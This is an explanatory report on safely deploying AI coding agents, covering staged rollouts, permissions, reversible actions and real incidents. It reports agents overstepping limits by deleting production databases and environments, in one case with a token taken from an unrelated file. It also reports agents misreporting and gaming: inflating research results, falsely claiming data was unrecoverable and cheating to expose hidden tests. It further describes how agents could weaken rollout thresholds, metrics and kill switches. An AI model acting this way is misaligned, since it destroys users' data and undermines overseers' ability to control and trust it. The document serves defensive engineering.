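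Cloudflare planned to add a circuit breaker to stop changes that happen too fast or affect too much. A limit of 50 withdrawals an hour would have stopped this task in under three minutes. Cloudflare also planned to take snapshots of the address data and release each one in stages, so that it could quickly return any customer to a working version.

### When data has to spread quickly

Cloudflare sent its bot file everywhere at once because attackers change their methods quickly, and the same argument applies to the checkout's fraud rules. Until a staged rollout finishes, some servers lack the new protection.

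That delay usually does much less harm than an outage. Suppose thieves are placing one fraudulent order a second and a new rule would stop them. Two minutes of staging would let through at most 120 more, while a 40-minute outage would lose 24,000 orders. If one file a year would cause such an outage without staging, then staging is worthwhile unless the checkout faces more than 200 such attacks a year. A fraudulent order may cost more than a lost one, because the shop also loses the goods. If it costs five times as much, the threshold falls to 40 attacks a year.

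Other companies accept a delay so that they can release this kind of data in stages. Microsoft updates the attack signatures and lists of suspicious addresses for Azure Front Door every day, through several stages with more than 12 hours of bake time. This data may be less urgent than Cloudflare's bot file, but CrowdStrike now releases even its rapid updates to one group of computers at a time, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Google has promised to spread global data in steps "regardless of the business need" for instant consistency.

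Slower rollouts delay customers' corrections. After the October outage, Microsoft lengthened the rollout of customers' settings from at most ten minutes to about 45, so a customer who blocked real visitors by mistake had to wait up to 45 minutes for the correction to reach every location. By March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues had reduced the time to about 20 minutes, partly because the Food Taster now tests settings on each server. A local test like this takes seconds, so it suits urgent data particularly well.

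The checkout team could still keep an instant path for a few simple changes, such as adding a stolen card to a block list. The file format should allow only card numbers, and each server should reject an update that adds more than 100 at once. A mistake could then block at most 100 cards per update. New fraud rules, which can affect every order, would still go to one server first.

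## When an agent writes and ships the code

An autonomous agent can operate feature flags as well as write code, so it can take a change all the way to every customer. Cloudflare proposed working this way when it announced Flagship in April 2026. Suppose the checkout team asks an agent to let returning customers pay with a saved card. The agent would work in a loop:

1. It writes the new code behind a flag and deploys it with the flag off, so customers see no difference.
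2. It turns the flag on for itself or a small test group and tries the function in production.
3. It watches the results.
4. If the metrics look good, it widens the rollout. If something breaks, it turns the flag off.

People set the limits beforehand instead of approving each step. Flagship logs every change to a flag, field by field, so the team can check later what the agent did.

Since the flag doesn't control shared code such as libraries, the deployment needs its own canary even with the flag off.

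Vercel's *Agent responsibly* describes a pipeline that releases every change in stages and, if the canary gets worse, automatically stops the rollout and reverses it. Vercel is also turning its operating rules into tools that agents can run. One, `safe-rollout`, connects a change to a flag, writes a rollout plan that includes the conditions for rolling back, and specifies how to check that the change works.

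The agent judges its own change in Cloudflare's loop, while separate software judges it in Vercel's pipeline. Vercel's arrangement is safer, provided the agent can't weaken the rollback conditions in its plan. The checkout team could use the pipeline to stage each deployment and the flag to control who sees the new function.

Cloudflare and Vercel both sell products for this kind of rollout, but they offer little evidence that it makes agents' changes safer. Cloudflare's announcement contains no results, and Flagship was still in closed beta. Vercel gives one example, a database failover it rehearsed in production in summer 2025. A real Azure outage the next year then had no effect on its customers. That is a good reason to rehearse failures, but it isn't evidence about code that agents ship. The best evidence for this kind of rollout comes from ordinary releases, such as the 1,100 deployments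 that Stripe's automatic checks rolled back in 2022.

### How agents' changes differ from people's

A bad change makes the same requests fail whether a person or an agent wrote it, so small stages, control groups and quick reversal also apply to agents' changes. But these practices developed around people, who write a few changes a day and usually know what they wrote.

Agents produce far more changes, and reviewers struggle to keep up. In a survey of more than 550 engineers by Temporal (2026), which sells software for running agents, the median respondent ran five agents and the average was 10.7. ETN's Finnish article *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports figures from the analytics company LinearB on 2.7 million pull requests, in which agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. The best-performing organisations merged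 79% of agents' changes within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's changes, and weaker organisations merged only 37% of agents' changes. One reason is that an agent's change may have no clear owner to see it through.

Agents' code can also look better than it is. Vercel calls it "dangerously convincing" because it follows the team's conventions and comes with tests and a polished description. In one of Vercel's examples, a database query passes every test but reads every row of the table in production. In another, a cache never deletes anything and grows until its server runs out of memory.

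In the past, a careful engineer writing the code might have foreseen that a change would fail only at full load, or that it would do damage a rollback couldn't repair. When an agent writes the code, perhaps nobody has considered either fault. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey by Undo, a debugging company, in which engineering leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. A canary can partly make up for this, since a team can detect and reverse a fault without understanding it, but it can't replace the judgement needed to foresee these two faults.

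Agents can repeat the same mistake across many changes. Suppose the checkout handles 1,000 requests a second with one database query each, and its agents have learned from an old example to look up the customer's address again whenever they need it. Each change adds 20 queries a second, a rise of at most 2%, and passes because the rollout plan allows up to 10%. After 40 such changes, the total is 1,800 queries a second, the limit of the database in the earlier example. At 120 changes a day, agents could reach it in eight hours. The team can prevent this by also comparing each release with a fixed version from, say, a month ago. It should record which model and instructions produced each change, so that when it finds a repeated mistake, it can search for other instances.

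An agent may also overstate its results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better method for training AI. Neither came close to matching a recent human method. Both models reran almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. This was a research task, but an agent that reports on its own canary release could inflate its results in a similar way.

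### Whether AI-written code causes more incidents

The largest set of measured outcomes comes from the *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) by Faros, which sells engineering analytics. The report uses two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, and compares each team's two quarters of least AI use with its two quarters of most. From the low-use to the high-use quarters, monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, bugs per developer by 54%, and changes merged without any review by 31.3%.

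Faros reports a 242.7% rise in incidents per merged change, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged changes per developer by 16.2%, so if the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per change would have risen by about 36%. The 242.7% figure would fit only if the teams had also lost about 60% of their developers. More likely, Faros had different data for different teams, and a few that started with almost no incidents pushed up the average. The 57.9% rise in monthly incidents seems the safer figure to use.

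Even that figure doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. AI use grew throughout the period, so Faros was largely comparing each team's past with its present, which is like judging a canary without a control group. The data also provides little evidence about autonomous agents, because most of the code came from people using AI tools and agents opened fewer than 1% of the changes.

Build records give an earlier warning because they show changes failing before they reach customers. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests, analysed 28 million runs for its 2026 report. According to Thoughtworks, a consultancy, only 70.8% of runs on main branches (the shared code that teams release from) succeeded, the lowest share in five years, and teams took an average of 72 minutes to recover from a failure. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from CircleCI's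 newsletter, reports that by August success rates had recovered and teams were repairing main branches faster, although most still weren't delivering any sooner. Some of the trouble early in the year may therefore have come from teams learning to use AI tools.

Vendor surveys give more alarming numbers but weaker evidence. In Undo's survey of 300 engineering leaders, 81% said their organisation had a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. If AI writes most of a company's code, most of its incidents will involve AI-written code even if that code is excellent. A useful survey would also report the incident rate for code that people wrote.

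Harness (2026), which sells deployment software, surveyed 700 engineers and managers. Among those who used AI coding tools several times a day, 69% said their teams often had deployment problems when AI-generated code was involved. They reported taking an average of 7.6 hours to resolve incidents, compared with 6.3 for weekly users. But 45% of the heaviest users deployed at least daily, compared with 15% of weekly users, so they had more chances to run into problems.

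DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, also relies on surveys, but it tries to compare similar people. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses answers from June and July 2025. RedMonk (2025) quotes its main estimate that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more instability, meaning more trouble with deployments. A year earlier, AI use was also associated with slower delivery, but by 2025 it was associated with faster delivery. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that speed had improved before stability.

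Google's DORA report *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) forecasts that companies adopting AI will see a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability, followed by larger gains. The report says that nobody can predict how deep the dip will be or how long it will last. InfoQ (2026) quotes DORA's warning that its financial calculations are also highly uncertain.

DORA and Faros disagree about whether strong engineering practices protect a team that uses AI. DORA argues that AI amplifies whatever strengths and weaknesses a team already has. Sev's summary of DORA's 2025 findings, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (2026), lists small batches, frequent commits and reliable rollbacks among the protections. Faros replies that in its data teams with strong practices deteriorated as much as the rest, and that surveys miss problems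 people haven't noticed yet.

The disagreement matters for staged rollouts, but neither side has measured how many customers each incident affected. In an incident count, a fault that a canary stops at 1% could look the same as a full outage, so good practices might greatly reduce the harm without changing the number of incidents.

Heavy AI use is probably associated with more production failures, but nobody has established how many more. A team can measure its own rates by recording whether an agent or a person wrote each change and counting how many of each turn out to be bad. The checkout team would need about 1,900 changes from agents and as many from people to tell a 4% rate from a 2% one, according to the sample-size formula used for canaries. Agents shipping 120 changes a day would reach that number in 16 days, but people shipping ten a day would need more than six months.

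### When changes arrive faster than rollouts finish

Suppose agents increase the checkout's output from ten changes a day to 120, and the team shortens each rollout to four hours. If it runs one at a time, it can complete six a day, so each has to include 20 changes. If 2% of changes are bad, the chance that a batch contains at least one is:

*1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%*

The team should therefore expect to roll back two of its six batches each day. Each rollback usually removes 19 good changes along with the bad one, and the good ones have to go out again in the next batch. Even if the team always finds the bad change in time, the average batch grows to about 30.

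If each change had its own rollout, the team wouldn't have to search for the faulty one, but each rollout could last only 12 minutes. At 1% of traffic, detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 65 minutes, so the team would miss many moderate faults.

The alternative is to overlap rollouts, with each change behind its own flag and exposed to its own random 1% of customers. Five changes arrive every hour. If each stays at 1% for ten hours, 50 are at that stage at any time, and the share of customers who have at least one of them is:

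*1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%*

About 9% of customers have two or more, so they may also meet conflicts that neither change would cause alone.

If faults are independent, this isn't as bad as it sounds. On average only one of the 50 changes is bad, and it reaches 1% of customers. But if all 50 changes contain the same mistake, it reaches 39% of customers while every rollout is still at its first stage. Limiting each change to 1% doesn't prevent that, so the team also needs a limit on total exposure:

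*total exposure = changes per hour × hours at the stage × share exposed to each*

In this example, total exposure is 5 × 10 × 1%, or 50%. The share of customers affected cannot exceed the total exposure, and is usually a little lower because some customers get several changes. With a 10% limit on total exposure, the checkout can have ten changes at 1% at the same time, and each can stay at 1% for two hours. Even if all ten are bad, at least 90% of customers get none of them. A fault that overloads the shared database can still affect everyone, so the database needs its own limit.

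The simplest way to enforce the limit is to divide 10% of customers into ten separate groups and allow one change per group. No customer has two new changes at once, and if one group's payments fail, the team knows which flag to turn off. The team would have to define these groups itself instead of using the flag service's random ones, and regularly change who is in them to spread the risk among customers.

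In two hours at 1%, a change receives 72,000 requests, enough to notice a doubling of the failure rate but too few to test rare functions. The change must then pass through wider stages, where total exposure can't be kept to 10%. If five changes an hour each spent two hours at 25%, total exposure would be 250%, meaning the average customer would have two and a half unproven changes at any time.

The checkout team can solve this by testing each change separately at 1% and then combining the ones that pass. If the first stage catches 90% of bad changes, only about 0.2% of those that pass are bad, so a batch of 20 has a 4% chance of containing one, instead of 33%. The team can turn on those 20 flags together and take the batch through the wider stages in four hours, with only one batch in progress. It would roll back a batch about once every four days instead of twice a day.

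These figures depend on a low rate of false alarms. Twelve independent checks that each flag 1% of good changes would together stop about 13 good changes a day. If agents write more than five changes an hour, the queue for the first stage will keep growing. The agents should then stop submitting changes until the queue shrinks, because raising the exposure limit instead would make customers' risk depend on how many changes the agents write.

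### What the agent must not control

The limits are useful only if the agent can't change them. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR notes that a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats, but a team still shouldn't assume that an agent will leave a check alone just because the team intends it to.

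| Control | What could happen if the agent can edit it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | It stops counting the failures that its change causes | Read them and suggest new ones |
| Thresholds | It raises the failure limit from 1% to 5% after a canary fails 3% of requests | Ask a person to change them |
| Stage limits | It goes from 1% of customers to all of them to finish sooner | Request the next stage, or reduce exposure |
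| Kill switch | It deletes the switch as unused code, or turns a faulty function back on | Turn off its own change |
| Log | It removes failed attempts from the record | Add entries |

An agent can do any of these things without bad intentions. If its task is to get saved cards to every customer by Friday, a strict threshold is one of the obstacles to meeting that deadline.

Because written instructions aren't enough to protect the controls, the checkout team should run the rollout software under a separate account and keep its settings in a repository where agents can't merge changes. The agent's account can request a stage, but only the rollout software can grant it. The agent must also be unable to get the rollout account's password by editing the build pipeline.

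Protecting the metrics is harder, because the application produces many of them and the agent writes the application. Suppose the agent's code catches every payment error and returns a normal page saying "Please try later". The server records a success, so the recorded failure rate falls as payments stop working. The team can guard against this by taking counts from sources that the agent's code doesn't control, such as the router and the bank's record of completed payments.

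Repeated attempts need a limit too. If a canary test catches a bad version 90% of the time and each test uses new traffic, an agent that submits the version ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting it through at least once. Counting attempts for each task and sending the task to an engineer after the second failure works better than requiring the agent to change the code between attempts, since the agent can meet that requirement by renaming a variable.

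A second agent can help with checking. Vercel is building read-only agents that continuously test whether assumptions about its production systems still hold. Such an agent can raise a false alarm or miss a fault, but it can't cause an outage. It may overlook the same things as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model, so it should only supplement measurements from real traffic.

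### A sample policy for the checkout

Vercel tells engineers to ship an agent's change only if they understand it and would accept responsibility for an incident it caused, while Cloudflare hopes that flags will free people from attending to every stage. Vercel's standard is hard to apply to every change. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 120 changes a day would take 40 hours. Cloudflare's approach suits a change to a help page but not a change to refunds.

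Faros recommends reviewing every change and deciding by risk whether the reviewer should be a human, an AI or both. The checkout's policy could follow the same principle.

| Risk class | Examples | Who reviews the code | How far the agent may go alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Help-page wording, an internal report | An AI reviewer | To all customers, if every check passes |
| Medium | Layout of the payment page, a new database query | An AI reviewer and one engineer | To 1%; an engineer approves wider stages |
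| High | Charges, refunds, logins, anything marked "no rollback" | Two engineers, at least one of whom can explain how it works | Deployment with the flag off; an engineer approves every stage, including staff tests |
| Protected | The five controls above, and the agent's own permissions | Two engineers | Nowhere; it may write a proposal, which a person deploys |

If 84 of the day's 120 changes are low-risk, 30 are medium-risk and six are high-risk, the engineers have 42 reviews to do. That takes 14 hours, or about a working day for two people.

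The deployment software should assign each change's class based on the files and services the change touches. An agent may move its change to a stricter class but not to a looser one. A rule based on size would be easy to get around, because an agent could split a new refund process into a dozen small changes. Size limits are still worth having because they help reviewers. Faros found that the average pull request grew by 51.3% as AI use increased.

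The policy also needs a point at which all agents stop deploying. With 120 changes a day and 2% of them bad, the checkout will average 2.4 bad changes a day. Seven or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 100, so at the seventh bad change in a day the software should pause every agent's deployments until an engineer has looked for a common cause. Agents should still be able to turn off their own changes during the pause.

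### Agents that update themselves

Some agents also change how they work by rewriting their standing instructions, saving lessons to memory or adding tools, while the underlying model stays the same. Suppose the checkout's coding agent notices that engineers often reject its changes for having too few tests, and adds an instruction to write more. That instruction will affect every change it writes from then on, so a bad instruction could do more damage than a single bad change to the checkout.

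Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes treating such an update like a software release:

1. **Candidate.** The agent proposes the update, which then stays frozen during testing.
2. **Audit.** A separate process tries the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks, which the agent hasn't used to develop the update.
3. **Canary.** If the update passes, it handles a limited amount of real work.
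4. **Commit.** If that also goes well, the update becomes permanent.

To pass the audit, the update must improve at least one chosen measure by a margin set in advance, without making any protected ability worse by more than a set amount. It must also pass every mandatory check, such as limits on which tools and data the agent can use, no matter how high it scores otherwise. If anyone uses the audit results to revise the update, the revised version must be audited on new tasks.

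The audit compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version, because small losses add up. Suppose each update were allowed to make the agent two percentage points worse at writing refund code than the previous version. After ten updates, the agent could be 20 points worse without failing a test. If each update is instead allowed to be at most two points worse than the same reference, the total loss stays within two points. The team will eventually want a newer reference, and Lonkar derives a limit on how much the agent can lose as the reference is repeatedly replaced.

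An update can also raise an AI grader's scores without improving the agent's work, for example if a new instruction makes the agent's explanations more confident. Lonkar therefore requires a second set of tasks for each candidate, on which the team compares the grader's scores with those from a more trusted method, such as a panel of people.

This makes the audit expensive. Lonkar's method relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of tasks needed to measure an average to within a distance *t*, with a probability *α* of error in one direction:

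*n = R² × ln(1 ÷ α) ÷ (2 × t²)*

*R* is the width of the range of possible values. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the difference between two versions runs from −1 to 1 and *R* is 2. For a distance of five percentage points and an *α* of 1%, the audit needs about 3,700 tasks. The grader's error is the gap between two such differences, so *R* is 4 and the second set needs about 14,700 tasks. If people spent five minutes on each task, grading one candidate on one measure would take more than 1,200 hours.

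Few teams could do that for every new line in an agent's instructions. If an automatic test can check whether the work is correct, it can replace both the AI grader and the panel. Otherwise the team can combine many small updates into one candidate, or accept a distance of ten points, which requires a quarter as many tasks. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation and says the framework still needs a trial on a real agent.

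Rolling back an update restores the agent's earlier configuration, but the team must have saved the agent's memory along with its instructions. Otherwise the restored agent will still read the lessons that the faulty version wrote. The code that the faulty version shipped also stays in production. If the update was live for three days, that could be 360 changes. To find them, the team needs a record of which version of the agent wrote each change.

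## When an agent acts directly on live systems

The checkout's policy for agents works only if every change goes through the release process, and an agent with a production password can skip that process. Suppose the team asks an agent to find out why refunds are slow. It finds a large table called `orders_old`, concludes that nobody uses it and deletes it to free up space. The refund program reads that table, so every refund fails.

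A canary can't limit this damage, because all 20 servers share the database and every customer is exposed immediately. A feature flag can turn off only code that an engineer has put behind it, and the agent's command isn't part of the program. Rolling back the checkout's code doesn't help either, because the old version reads the same missing table. If the agent's password also gives access to the backups, the agent can delete those too.

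### Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services reportedly had a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, its AI coding tool, make some changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary of the report.

Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The company says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a spending tracker for customers, in one of 39 Regions, and that no customers asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. Amazon has since made peer review compulsory for production access.

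The two accounts of the December event are mostly compatible. According to The Standard, Amazon told Reuters that the event was brief, but in its public statement Amazon gives no duration and doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The accounts conflict mainly over a second incident, which several employees reportedly confirmed and linked to another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls that claim "entirely false".

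A blue-green deployment also replaces an environment, but it keeps the old one until the new one works. If the Financial Times is right, Kiro deleted the old environment first, which left engineers with nothing to switch back to.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane describes how he lost the company's production database on 24 April 2026. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

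The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. This required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. A single request deleted the production database in nine seconds, and the backups stored in the same volume appeared to be deleted too.

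Crane published his account about 30 hours later. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the rest. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS is "back up with all their data". Crane also reported the recovery, and Tom's Hardware describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters.

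TechRound reported that Railway's founder said the recovery took about 30 minutes once engineers started work. Crane had contacted him within ten minutes of the deletion and still had no answer 30 hours later. So nearly all of the delay came before the repair began, and a rehearsed recovery procedure would probably have avoided most of it.

Crane says every Railway token has unlimited permissions. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one project or environment, but admits that this option wasn't obvious when creating one. Even that limit might not have prevented the deletion. Crane's token was for managing domains, presumably including production ones, and a token limited to the production environment could still have deleted the production volume, so he needed one that could only manage domains.

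### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was running a 12-day experiment with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his production database after he had told it to make no changes. *Overeager Coding Agents* puts the loss at more than 1,200 records.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later wrote, in a post quoted by LatestLY, that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". But Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, so it is unclear how much Replit's rollback tool contributed to the recovery. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback included database changes.

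Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company started automatically separating development databases from production ones, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to NDTV, Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding data he still had. After an incident like this, a team should check the hosting platform's own list of backups and ask its staff before relying on an agent's report that the data is gone.

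### Permission or autonomy?

Amazon treats the Kiro incident as a failure of permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes a similar view of PocketOS, where one credential gave access to resources that were supposed to fail independently. If Crane's token hadn't been able to delete volumes, the agent couldn't have used it to delete one, whatever its reasoning.

But few engineers would respond to a mismatched credential by searching unrelated files for a token and deleting a volume. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to the agent's behaviour. Users rarely list everything that is off-limits, so an agent has to infer the limits and may take a step that seems to serve the task but the user never approved.

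*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents judge those limits. The researchers built 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a test deployment, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. Some versions named the exact target, while others used a phrase like "the old one". The system and the correct action were the same across all versions of a task. They tested five combinations of coding tool and model with approval prompts turned off.

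When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56–68% of runs, depending on the combination. Vague targets caused the most trouble. The share of safe actions fell from 67.9% when the target was fully named to 8.6% when it was described most vaguely. Warnings about possible damage made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. They also exceeded the necessary scope most often on live systems, in 77.2% of runs for infrastructure and monitoring tasks, compared with at most 37.6% for tasks that didn't touch running systems.

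These rates don't predict real incidents, because many of the instructions were deliberately vague and some of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger models may do better, though Crane was using a flagship model.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but agents that run more commands would cause such outages more often. Suppose one in 10,000 production commands is a destructive mistake, whether a person or an agent runs it. An engineer who runs 50 commands a day would make one such mistake every 200 days on average, while a group of agents running 5,000 a day would make one every two days. A role that was tolerable for engineers can therefore be far too broad for agents, even if they make mistakes at the same rate.

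The checkout team should fix permissions first, because it can test whether a token can delete a volume but can't be sure what an agent will decide. The agent's judgement still matters for jobs that need permission to delete, such as clearing out old data.

### What would have stopped each incident

| Incident | What would have prevented it | What would have made recovery faster |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | A role that can't delete the environment, or a colleague's approval of the deletion | Keeping the old environment until the new one worked |
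| PocketOS | A token that can only manage domains | Delayed deletion, which Railway's dashboard already had |
| Replit | A production database that the agent can't write to | Checking the available backups first |

All of these would have worked equally well against an engineer's mistake or a faulty script. Written instructions had already failed in two of the cases. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and Crane says that both Cursor's rules and his own project's rules forbade destructive commands.

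### Limiting what an agent can do

Vercel has built several of these protections into Vercel Agent, which investigates problems in customers' production systems and can fix them with approval. Vercel says most agents instead inherit all the permissions of the person using them.

The first protection is to give the agent its own identity. Vercel Agent acts under its own name, and the log records who asked for each change, who approved it and that the agent carried it out. If the checkout's agent used an engineer's account, the team couldn't tell the agent's commands from the engineer's, or block the agent without also locking out the engineer.

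The agent's access is read-only by default, so it can view logs, metrics and deployments but can't change them. This access is enough for most investigations. It still carries some risk because logs may contain customers' details or passwords.

To change something, the agent has to propose a plan. Suppose the checkout's cache contains wrong prices and the agent proposes to clear it. When an engineer approves, the platform gives the agent a short-lived permission for that task alone. Each call the agent makes must then pass three checks:

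1. Does the approved plan cover this action?
2. Does the agent's token allow it?
3. Do the team's existing permissions allow it?

If the agent tries to delete the orders database while clearing the cache, the first check blocks it. The checks run on Vercel's platform, so they don't depend on the model following instructions. Once the plan is complete, the agent goes back to read-only access. Any code it writes runs in a temporary virtual machine isolated from live systems.

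This is a sensible design, but Vercel hasn't published test results for it. It also protects only access that goes through Vercel. An agent restricted this way could still find a powerful token in a file, as Crane's did, and use it to contact another company's service directly. The checkout team therefore has to remove long-lived tokens from every machine where an agent can read files.

### Making a destructive action recoverable

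A preview shows what an action would do. Suppose an agent wants to delete 300 test orders but has connected to the wrong database. A preview showing that the command would delete 2.1 million production orders makes the mistake obvious. The data may change after the preview, so the software should run the command only if it would still affect exactly the same rows.

Railway's dashboard has a similar feature called staged changes, which collects edits for review and applies them only when someone deploys. The PocketOS agent called the API directly, which skipped this review. A preview is therefore reliable only if every route to the data requires one, including the API.

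Delayed deletion would have made the PocketOS incident much easier to fix. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that API deletions would have the same delay. Deleting a volume still takes down the service that uses it, but someone can undo the deletion and restore the service.

For a small company, 48 hours may be too short. Crane's database disappeared on a Friday afternoon, so the delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before a team that takes weekends off was back at work. A week would be safer. The agent also must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the bin. Delayed deletion doesn't help if the agent overwrites data instead of deleting it, so the team still needs backups.

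Those backups need their own credentials and should ideally be stored with a different hosting company. In *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a discussion on Railway's support forum, a staff member advises keeping an off-site copy of anything important. Railway is also separating backups from volumes so that one deletion can't remove both.

The last protection is a limit on how much an agent can change at once, like the cap that would have stopped Cloudflare's faulty clean-up task within three minutes. The team has to choose carefully what to count. A limit of ten objects per hour wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because the agent deleted only one volume. A better limit for the checkout would count the customer records affected, including those inside any table or volume the agent deletes.

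### When people approve by habit

Approval prompts, which seem like the simplest protection, slow people down and soon become routine. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who turned off their agents' prompts because the interruptions slowed their work. Their machines also held credentials for production databases, and two of the agents deleted whole tables from those databases. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the deletions did no harm and nobody treated them as a security incident, although the next task might have involved a table that mattered.

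People who leave permission prompts on may not read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more direct test, Anthropic showed 1,053 testers a dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. Hyrax reports that only 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses an AI classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands.

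Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap between the engineers and the automatic check is large. If the checkout's agents attempted one dangerous command a week, at these rates engineers would let through about 45 a year and the automatic check about six. Even six a year is too many without limits on the agents' permissions.

Approvals also take up engineers' time. If agents ask for approval 500 times a day and each answer takes ten seconds, the team spends almost an hour and a half a day on a check that misses most of the dangerous commands.

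People seem to pay more attention to plans. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of them, which supports Vercel's decision to ask for approval once per plan. But a user may reject a plan because it would produce clumsy code, so the figure doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous step. The checkout team could let agents read freely, block the most destructive commands and ask engineers to approve only a few plans a day. Each plan should come with a preview, so that the engineer sees the effects as well as the agent's description of them.

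### Systems that undo an agent's actions

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also tries to make agents' actions reversible by default. It argues that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so its system lets the agent act first and gives the user a way to undo the result.

GoEX offers two methods for undoing database changes. Versioning keeps the database transaction open until the user accepts or cancels the change. This guarantees that the change can be undone cleanly, but other users may have to wait. Reversal applies the change immediately and has a language model write a second command to undo it. GoEX can test both commands on a small imitation of the database, but the undo command may still be wrong. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements.

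*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects of an agent's actions until it has checked the whole task. It makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in a queue. Checking the whole task can catch problems that don't show up in any single step, such as when an agent reads a password in a log, summarises the log and posts the summary in a chat channel.

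The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. In one task, Cordon blocked a mass deletion in a folder where the agent was allowed to work because the number of files exceeded a limit. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well it handles other risks. Tasks took about 23% longer on average when the user approved everything.

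They also tested recovery in 15 trials where an agent's step had failed. Cordon removed every trace of the step, and the task could continue each time. Restoring the files with Git, the usual version-control tool, typically left 73 differences behind, and the task could never continue. When they added Git's clean-up command, the task could continue in 12 of the 15 trials.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, combine snapshots of the agent's own machine with compensating actions that reverse changes to outside services. Before the agent changes a database row, Planarian saves the old values. It undoes changes starting with the most recent, and it blocks any request it cannot reverse. In a speed test on 50 database tasks, this added about 3% to the total time, but the reported results don't include how often the undo worked correctly.

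Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using, which isn't true of the checkout. Suppose an agent wrongly edits an order's delivery address at 14:00, the customer changes the quantity at 14:05, and an engineer undoes the agent's edit at 14:10. If the software restores the whole row to its state before the agent's edit, it also erases the customer's change.

*EvoUndo* (2026) tested ways to undo one change without losing a second, legitimate change made after it. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tests because it also erased the second change. Saving only the parts that the first change affected worked best, but this requires knowing exactly which parts those are. Although the tests used the agent's own software, a team that restores an old backup over its live database loses later orders in the same way.

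An agent may also repeat its mistake after a rollback if it doesn't know what went wrong. Planarian therefore shows the agent what happened in earlier attempts, and *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a similar system that does the same.

### What undo cannot reach

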